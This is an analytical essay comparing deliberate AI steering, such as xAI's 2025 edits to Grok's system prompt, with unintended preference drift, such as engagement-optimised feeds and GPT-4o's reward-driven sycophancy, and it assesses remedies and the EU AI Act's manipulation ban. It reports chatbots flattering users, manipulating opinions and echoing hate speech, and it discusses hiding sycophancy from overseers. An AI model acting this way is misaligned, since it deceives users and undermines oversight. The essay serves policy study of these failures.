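# Remedies for deliberate AI manipulation and for preference drift that no one intended

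## How does deliberate steering differ from unintended drift?

An AI system that ranks posts, recommends videos or answers questions can change what its users want. Sometimes a person or company that controls the system intends this change. It can also happen without anyone intending it, when engineers train the system to increase some quantity, such as clicks or viewing time, and people whose tastes have shifted in a certain direction click and watch more, so that training favors the shift. Proposed remedies include bans on manipulation, disclosure rules, new training objectives, audits and lessons for users, but a remedy that works well against one cause may not address the other.

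Deliberate steering is easiest to see in a chatbot. Its operator (the company or person that controls its training, instructions and deployment) can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types, telling it to favour a party or to talk people into a loan. The operator does not have to explain how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of ways to expose such tactics to users, cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

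A social media feed can have a similar effect without any such instruction. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes or more, none of which was anger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) took the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown first to each of 806 users that February, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about all of them. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (about half the usual spread of scores in the chronological feed), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They left readers feeling worse about the other side, and readers valued the political tweets among them less than those in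 the chronological feed. Readers also reported more of every emotion the survey covered, with the largest increase in anger. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for what brings users back.

That audit measured effects at a single moment, and Milli and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which followed users for up to three months, found no significant change in hostility between parties. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026), however, reports a 2023 field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on policy and current news in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no matching effect, partly because users kept following the activist accounts the algorithm had shown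 them. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the co-authors works, notes that self-reported partisanship did not change over the weeks of the study. So there is decent evidence that a feed can shift opinions on current issues, but much less evidence that it changes deeper commitments.

### Wanting, doing and believing

A preference is what a person wants or values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) counts as a preference any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. Preferences in this sense concern how the world ought to be, whereas beliefs concern how it is. Behaviour is what the person does. Opinions about a policy are not quite the same as preferences, and neither are clicks.

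Commercial feeds are designed to treat behaviour, such as a click or a long pause, as a sign of what a person wants, because behaviour is what they can record. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch as "functional, not intended". The system works as designed, but the signals it uses diverge from what people value. Behaviour also influences preference. Franklin and colleagues point to evidence that people often do something first and come to like it afterwards, so a feed that gets someone to watch a kind of video can help create the taste it later records.

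Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put this into symbols. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's preferences at time $t$, $b_t$ for her beliefs and $x_t$ for the state of the world around her. Then

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the AI system's action and $m_t$ is the way the interface presents things and asks for input. What she wants tomorrow depends on what she wants and believes today and on both of those influences. The split between $a_t$ and $m_t$ is useful here, because the trained model determines $a_t$ while designers and institutions set $m_t$. Keeping beliefs separate matters too. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed their educational preferences. A chatbot that argues for a party will probably work mostly through beliefs in this way,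 while a feed can alter a taste without making any claim at all.

Deliberate steering is influence on people's preferences or views that someone in control of an AI system chose to bring about. Preference drift is a change in people's preferences that an AI system's optimisation causes without anyone having chosen it.

Optimisation can change a person's preferences without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small worked example. An AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the content and rates the first showing at −100. But that showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing at +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, three rounds come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over three or more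 rounds the best-scoring policy is always to convert him. This happens because the objective (the quantity the system is trained to increase) includes Bob's later ratings, which depend on what the system did to him earlier.

### Incentive, intent, covertness, harm

"Manipulation" is the usual word for both deliberate steering and unintended drift, which blurs the difference between them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the term down along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These axes suit this comparison because the paper is mainly concerned with manipulation that no designer intended.

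An incentive to influence exists when changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise a system's score in training. A causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward, can reveal this incentive. The incentive exists if any path from a decision to the reward passes through the user's state of mind. A feed that maximises engagement over many visits has such a path, because today's post changes the user's state of mind, which affects the clicks the system is rewarded for tomorrow.

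A training set-up can give a system an incentive to manipulate people, but the system may never act on it. The data may be too thin, the training too short or the model too weak, or training may settle on another strategy that scores well enough. Manipulation can also appear where the objective gives no particular incentive for it. Language models learn from novels and web pages, some of which contain manipulative talk, and can reproduce it. A chatbot can also follow its operator's hidden instruction to manipulate people without ever having been rewarded for changing anyone.

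Intent can belong to the operator, in the ordinary sense, or to the system, in a functional sense. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status and does not excuse designers. Their definition is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that behaves manipulatively by chance.

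Several researchers have tried to make the functional sense precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done otherwise, and had no option with higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. Checking this requires knowing the system's model of the world and its utility function, and neither is available for inspection in a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest something closer to an experiment, which changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether its behaviour adapts. A feed that kept finding new ways to hold influence over a user as old ways stopped working would look like a planner, even if every engineer at the company opposed what it was doing.

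Philosophers also disagree about how much intent a human manipulator needs. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, not that they be aware of an intent to manipulate. Legal definitions of manipulation differ on intent too. Baron's account matters for operators because it seems to fit a company that sets a target for viewing time and takes no interest in how its system meets that target.

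Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where a person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not agree. Both opening examples are covert, but for different reasons. The operator who wrote the chatbot's instructions knows what they contain and could tell the user. With a drifting feed, nobody may know about the influence, because even designers do not fully understand what a complex model has learned from its data.

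Harm is the hardest axis to assess. Some covert influence seems to do good, such as making organ donation the default on a form, though one can still object that it bypasses the person's deliberation. The paper cites a definition from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if she would on balance have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a feed or a chatbot requires knowing how the person would have turned out without it.

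### Changed compared with what?

The baseline is how a person's preferences would have developed without the influence being judged, and every way of choosing it has problems. The simplest choice is the person as she was at the start, but this counts every significant change as harm, even though people change anyway and often welcome it. For example, a news service changes a reader's beliefs by keeping her informed, and she subscribed for that reason.

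Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare the system with one that does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of states that a person's preferences pass through, $\pi$ for the system's way of acting and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for inaction. The system influences her if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

that is, if her likely path differs from the one she would have taken in its absence. This is clean as mathematics. For a real feed it is unclear what "doing nothing" would be: a random selection, a chronological one, a competitor's feed, or no social media at all? Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed and saw the flaw in it themselves. Over time the algorithm affects whom people choose to follow, and so it affects the chronological feed too. The X experiment found just that.

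Inaction can also be the wrong standard even when it can be defined. Kanwal and Tran point out that a no-intervention baseline helps to limit manipulation but fails where a person's existing course already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They add that the fair comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor. Holding a system to what a person used to want does not help either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies the problem across whole populations, warns that a system tied closely to people's historical preferences will fit them less and less as their surroundings change.

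A rule forbidding AI systems to influence preferences would abolish maths tutors and therapy chatbots, which exist to change their users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered a less restrictive rule, under which a system may influence a person only if each of her possible selves, before and after the change, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case only inaction passes. They compared eight such formal objectives and found that each either permits influence a person might not want or is impractically cautious. They also showed that one can retell Bob's story, with the mathematical structure unchanged, so that the influence looks desirable. The mathematics alone therefore does not capture what makes his conversion objectionable.

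Franklin and colleagues look for the difference in how people regard their own preferences. They distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, though they do not draw the boundaries sharply. They also describe two further kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are preferences about what to prefer, such as a person's wish not to have the racist instincts she has. Preference-change preferences concern the process, and here Franklin and colleagues favour influence that engages a person's capacity for reflective choice, has her interest in mind and helps her towards her own goals. On this view, a woman who asks an app to help her enjoy running has no complaint if it succeeds, but she would have one if it had used subliminal means, because she could not correctly understand why she enjoyed running.

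This is more useful than a ban on influence, but it still has the baseline problem. Bob rejects the influence before his conversion and approves of it afterwards. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sensibly suggest asking people for their view in advance and again later, but somebody must still decide which answer counts. The problem is more serious for drift than for steering. One can object to a hidden instruction without measuring how much anyone's preferences changed, whereas with drift the change may be the only thing to object to.

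### Motive, mechanism and effect

This suggests that a remedy fails when it acts on something the cause lacks. A remedy can act on motive (what someone meant to do), mechanism (how engineers train the system or what instructions the operator gives it), or effect (what happens to people). A penalty for intentional manipulation acts on motive, so it would fail against drift that no one intended.

No one intends drift, so a rule against intending to manipulate doesn't apply to it. Deliberate steering is intended, but it may work through a single sentence in a system prompt, which a better training objective would leave in force. A remedy therefore has to address the specific mechanism at work. Drift and steering also differ in how hard the engineering is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that producing a particular influence is quite simple, because the system can be rewarded for that outcome,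 while stopping a system from causing unwanted influence as a side effect is much harder.

A remedy based on effects could apply to both deliberate steering and unintended drift, but it would need a baseline, which raises the problems just described, and a way to measure slow changes in people who are also changing for many other reasons.

Many real cases combine steering and drift. An operator may edit a system prompt or retrain a chatbot on purpose and get behaviour that nobody planned, as happened to some extent in the 2025 incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Or an owner may keep a metric because he likes the drift it causes. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, treats building goals such as maximum engagement into a system as intentional manipulation at the design stage, which would make nearly every commercial feed a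 case of steering. That seems too strong when the designers had no idea what the goal would do to people, but right once they have measured the effect and kept the metric anyway, because they are then choosing that effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a company repeatedly retrains and tunes a system on short-term measures and thereby pushes it towards whatever long-term influence raises profits most. Each engineer keeps the version with the better numbers, and none of them has to know why the numbers improved. Outsiders can seldom tell these situations apart. The X experiment established that opinions moved, and in which direction, but the measurement would look the same whether or not anyone at the company had wanted the change.

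## Would the remedies for Grok and GPT-4o have worked if swapped?

In 2025, people at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, and its political answers changed. The same year, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people. Both companies announced remedies. Working out what each company's remedies would have done at the other gives a rough test of how far a remedy depends on the cause. This thought experiment covers only what the chatbots said. Neither company reported measuring whether its users came to want different things.

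### Grok: edits to the instructions

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. When users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk. Within days some of them noticed a new line in its system prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). He said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had nothing to do with it. xAI removed the line, and when Euronews (2025) checked, Grok was naming Musk again.

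Babuschkin counted this as a success for openness, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. But the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out. In April the AI news site put the misinformation question to Grok 2 and Grok 3 again and got only evasive answers, even after rephrasing it. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The site suspected that xAI had retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. When someone asked for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). None of this proves that xAI retrained Grok to protect Musk, but if it did, publishing the prompt would not reveal the change.

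At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok's replies to questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog mentioned a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It did not say what happened to that person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers round the clock for problems the automatic systems missed.

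The promise to publish soon faced a harder case, because two different sets of instructions were in use in July. xAI updated its public instructions over the 4 July weekend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new line that told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another line told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users complained of a tilt to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI kept these edits even though the public could see them.

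The second set was hidden. xAI said, in an account that the Dutch website *Groks instructies* reproduces, that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July an update to code "upstream" of the bot added a block of old instructions to whatever Grok received. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI switched off its replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. The company ran ablations, removing one piece at a time to see which mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to echo leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech. In a post that CBS News quoted, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

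Publishing a system prompt helps only to the extent that it matches the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

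After the July incident xAI kept editing Grok's system prompt. On 11 July it told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. To measure the effect of such edits, The New York Times used Grok's developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had previously used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that under the May prompt Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" on that subject and promised a fix. Under the July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

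Overall, more than half the answers had moved right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers. That comparison is the best evidence that the instructions, and not the training, produced the tilt on X. A few lines of text are also a clumsy tool, since they moved Grok a long way and sometimes in a direction Musk presumably did not want.

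In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* still credited xAI with publishing its prompts regularly. The promise seems to have lapsed soon afterwards. In September 2026 xAI updated several of its GitHub repositories, but the one for its prompts had not changed since 18 November 2025. xAI may not have edited its prompts in those ten months, but that is hard to believe, because it had revised them several times in one month of 2025. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems.

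### GPT-4o: a change in the reward

OpenAI's fault began in training. Between launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the spring of 2025, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The last began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and was available to everyone the next day. It made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the plan had promise. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

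According to that post-mortem, the model writes responses in the last stage of training, and several reward signals score them. One signal may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the weight of each signal strongly affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

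OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple one shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of a main signal $r_{\text{main}}$ and a user-feedback signal $r_{\text{user}}$:

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w \, r_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If user feedback has weight $w = 0$, the honest answer scores higher overall, 1.0 to 0.6. At $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, and the main signal still gives the honest answer the higher score.

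OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users in the A/B tests preferred the version that became the update and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that version felt off, and three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's post-mortem differs slightly, saying that some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In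 both accounts, management gave the test results more weight than these concerns and released the update.

OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy when the company released the model. Its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching related problems, but it had not made either part of that process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

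By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including personality, hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, might let volunteers try some updates first, and would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

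### xAI's remedies at OpenAI

Publishing GPT-4o's system prompts would not have exposed the reward. This was nearly tested, because a user had extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the Sunday fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt asked ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe" and the new one warned against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had already written that the system message at launch had unintended effects. Anyone reading those texts would have blamed the line about the vibe. But OpenAI later said that this line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

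So readers of the prompt came away with a plausible but wrong explanation. A complete, dated history of the prompt would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the suspicious line was older than the flattery and so could hardly explain it alone. Outsiders would then have known to look elsewhere. They still could not have learned from the history that OpenAI had changed what it rewarded, because the effects of a reward are stored in the model's trained weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can read those as sentences.

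Review of edits would also have done little for GPT-4o. xAI wanted to stop one person from changing the chatbot without colleagues knowing, but many people at OpenAI knew about the update, and the company tested, discussed and approved it. Another reviewer would have seen the same encouraging figures. The process lacked a rule that a tester's unease could outweigh a good A/B result, which OpenAI then adopted.

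Round-the-clock monitoring is the one xAI promise that would transfer well to GPT-4o, because it involves checking what the chatbot says, whatever the cause. OpenAI was already doing a version of this. It watched early use and feedback for two days after the rollout, and users complained loudly from the start. A dedicated team might have acted a day sooner, but still after the update had gone out to everyone.

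The system prompt did help OpenAI repair the model. The company says its Sunday edit to the prompt quickly mitigated much of the harm, although the fault lay in training. But an instruction not to flatter can also make flattery harder to notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune (2025) that a company might end up teaching its model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If that happened, the complaints that alerted OpenAI would stop, but some of the flattery would continue.

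### OpenAI's remedies at xAI

A better reward would not have stopped the February or May edits. In both cases the training was working roughly as xAI had advertised, and someone then added an instruction to the prompt. In February the trained model was giving the unwelcome answer about Musk, and the edit took away the sources it needed. In the formula above, editing the prompt does not change $R$ or anything the model learned from it.

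Rewards could help in one way, if engineers used them to train a model to refuse certain instructions from its operator, such as an order to hide sources that criticise the owner. This might work against a lone employee, since the chatbot would refuse the instruction or at least be less obedient. It is weak protection against a company, which decides what to reward and can train the refusal away.

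Sycophancy tests would have missed the February and May edits to Grok for a different reason. They measure whether a chatbot tries to please the user, but the February edit made Grok favour its owner, and the May edit made it talk about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball.

The swap would have partly worked for Grok's July failure. If xAI's account is right, the old instructions made Grok copy the tone of whoever was addressing it and give extreme answers to be engaging. That is sycophancy, like GPT-4o's, except that it came from written instructions instead of training. A test that sent Grok hostile posts and checked whether it joined in would probably have caught the problem, provided that xAI ran it on the complete system, including the added instructions.

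xAI says that it did run tests of this kind. Its statement describes checks on the underlying model, then end-to-end tests of the bot with its system prompt, using a range of X users' personas. Outsiders cannot judge how good these were. When Grok 4 appeared that same month, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI had claimed internal evaluations but published no safety report. In any case the tests did not catch a change to the surrounding code, perhaps because nobody thought of it as a new release. OpenAI's lesson from its own failure was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it would have served xAI well here. A rule that blocks any change, including a line of code upstream, until the whole system passes its tests would have had a fair chance of stopping the July posts. It would also have stopped the May edit, if the software enforced the rule. The person who made that edit got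 around a review process, so a rule that relied on people following it would have failed in the same way.

None of this helps with the edits that xAI made openly. The holiday-weekend instructions and those of 11 July came from a company whose owner had been promising to change Grok's answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". A launch-blocking test needs somebody at the company who wants to block the launch, and here a test for political slant could have shown the result the company wanted.

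### What might have caught both

The most promising remedy for both cases is a fixed set of questions that someone puts to the finished product, with its real prompt and surrounding code, before and after every change. Using it would not require knowing whether a prompt, a reward or a software update was responsible. The New York Times did something like this with its 41 questions, though after the fact and through the developer interface. A similar set that included a few questions designed to elicit flattery would very likely have caught the problem in GPT-4o. Almost any list of ordinary questions would have caught the May edit, since Grok was bringing up South Africa in answers about television.

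Such a test finds only the problems its designers thought to include. OpenAI's evaluations were broad, but they did not test for flattery. This is a reason to keep human testers who can report that something feels off even when they can't name it, and to let them delay a release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling such testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

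Someone outside the company would also have to see the results. An internal test protects against accidents, such as OpenAI's failure, and against rogue employees, but not against managers who like what the test shows. The New York Times could measure Grok's tilt partly because xAI kept a public history of its prompts. This is the strongest argument for publishing them, and a reason to regret that updates to the repository stopped. But the April change in Grok's answers about Musk shows why a log of prompts alone is too narrow. A useful log would also record changes to training and to the surrounding code, if only in outline, so that an outsider who notices a shift in the answers knows what changed that week.

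Rollback works against both causes too, since it removes a change whatever the motive behind it. It is quicker for a prompt, which xAI could restore almost immediately, than for a model, which took OpenAI a day. But it needs an earlier version worth returning to. OpenAI restored a GPT-4o version from March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o's less validating successor, GPT-5, did not arrive until August. The company also chooses which version to restore, and on 15 July xAI restored a prompt that invited "politically incorrect" answers.

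### Why these were easy cases

Users spotted the Grok edits within hours or days, and the GPT-4o update lasted one weekend. Both were easy to notice because Grok answered a question about HBO with talk of genocide and GPT-4o praised a soggy cereal cafe. Milder changes at the same two companies caused much less trouble for the people responsible. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had, and the company did not roll anything back. The March version survived the April crisis and became the default again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they do not tie these to any one version. At xAI, the softer answers about Musk in April drew far less attention than the clumsy line in February that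 had aimed at the same result.

The comparison also depends on who at xAI intended what, which is still disputed. The company blames a new employee for the February edit and an unnamed person for the May one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that, almost since Grok's launch, people have asked whether Musk or his lieutenants meddle with its answers. The case that the July edits were deliberate steering is strong, because Musk publicly announced that he would change the answers and the instructions then changed. For February and May, there is little evidence beyond the company's word and how convenient the results were. If an employee acted alone each time, compulsory review is the right remedy and would probably have prevented both edits. If the employee was following orders or doing what he thought his employer wanted, a reviewer working for the same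 employer might well have approved.

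## Do bans on manipulation require proof of intent?

If a law punished only intentional manipulation, a case against xAI over the February and May edits to Grok would depend on who ordered them and why, which only people inside the company know. The first draft of the manipulation ban in the European Union's AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), was limited to intentional manipulation, but the final text applies if a system has either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. This removes the most obvious obstacle to using the ban against preference drift. Other conditions remain, and some of them exempt deliberate steering as well.

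### From "in order to" to "the effect"

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "in order to" as requiring intent, and noted that the ban's explanatory recital mentioned intention three times. They expected the ban to have little practical effect, because few vendors would admit to such an intention and sellers of digital products already disguise what their products are for. Makers of stalking software, for instance, sell it as a way to keep track of children. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

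They also objected to the harm condition. Harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to prove, and they said critics often see this in personalisation and in the measurement of "dwell" time, which is how long people linger on something. They also read the recital as excluding harm that arises from how a system interacts with its own user base, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app.

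The European Parliament rewrote the clause in June 2023. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) reproduces the new wording, which added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the subliminal ones, extended the ban to groups, and required only "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. The final law kept these changes with minor rewording. Unlike the draft, it also covers financial harm, but it requires the harm to be "significant". So the amendments that dropped the need for intent also raised the harm threshold, which slow drift is least likely to reach.

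### What an authority has to show

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its reading of it two days later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an authority has to establish four things:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
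3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, meaning that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition and describes the threshold as high.

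The European Commission reads "purposefully" manipulative techniques in the second condition as those designed to undermine people's autonomy, or those that "objectively aim" to. Paragraph 69 of the guidelines extends this to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, so on this reading the word does not restore the old intent requirement. The Commission says a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation is a way to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. It cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues for the point about training data. The paragraph fits GPT-4o's flattery well, although the paragraph was published more than two months before the April update.

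Paragraph 69 also makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, which does not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A chatbot that occasionally reproduces a guilt trip from a novel would presumably qualify, but behaviour that training has systematically rewarded is harder to classify. Franklin and colleagues borrow a test that may help, under which an AI system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. A chatbot that flatters because flattery scores well would probably meet this test, so its flattery would not be incidental.

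In practice, the exception shifts the argument from what a company intended to what precautions it took. OpenAI would have had a weak case for the exception because it released the April 2025 update without a test for sycophancy.

Paragraphs 83 and 84 of the guidelines cover the third condition. Intent to distort behaviour satisfies it, but an authority can also rely on effects alone. The effects need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that they are likely, including scientific knowledge and data on how the system affects people in real life. It also does not matter how long the harm takes to appear, and the European Commission gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. This is the most useful passage for anyone who wants to use the ban against preference drift.

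However, under paragraph 57 of the guidelines, authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A court that took a narrow view could reasonably decide that a technique is purposeful only if a person had a purpose in using it, and the effect-based reading would then cover much less. Regulators seem to accept the guidelines for now. *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, follows them.

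### A political chatbot, a flatterer and a feed

If an operator secretly instructs a chatbot to favour one political party and the system prompt leaks, intent is easy to show. The Act probably covers the technique too, because a chatbot that gives false or misleading information is deceptive, and the European Commission describes subliminal techniques broadly enough to include unnoticed influence on people's opinions. It is harder to show that the chatbot led a user to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, as the Act requires. A change in her views on taxes is not enough. A vote would count, but because ballots are secret, an authority would have to argue from averages across users.

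The political chatbot almost certainly does not meet the harm condition. The guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, though broader harm to society can add to these in certain cases. Someone who votes for a party she would not otherwise have supported has suffered none of the main harms. The nearest examples in the guidelines are chatbots that promote terrorist content or encourage violence against minorities. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 might come close to that, but the political tilt that The New York Times measured would not. So the clearest kind of deliberate steering can be lawful under the EU's ban on manipulation. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to disclose their targeting methods and obtain explicit consent for using personal data, but an operator that slants its own chatbot's answers is not obviously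 placing an advertisement.

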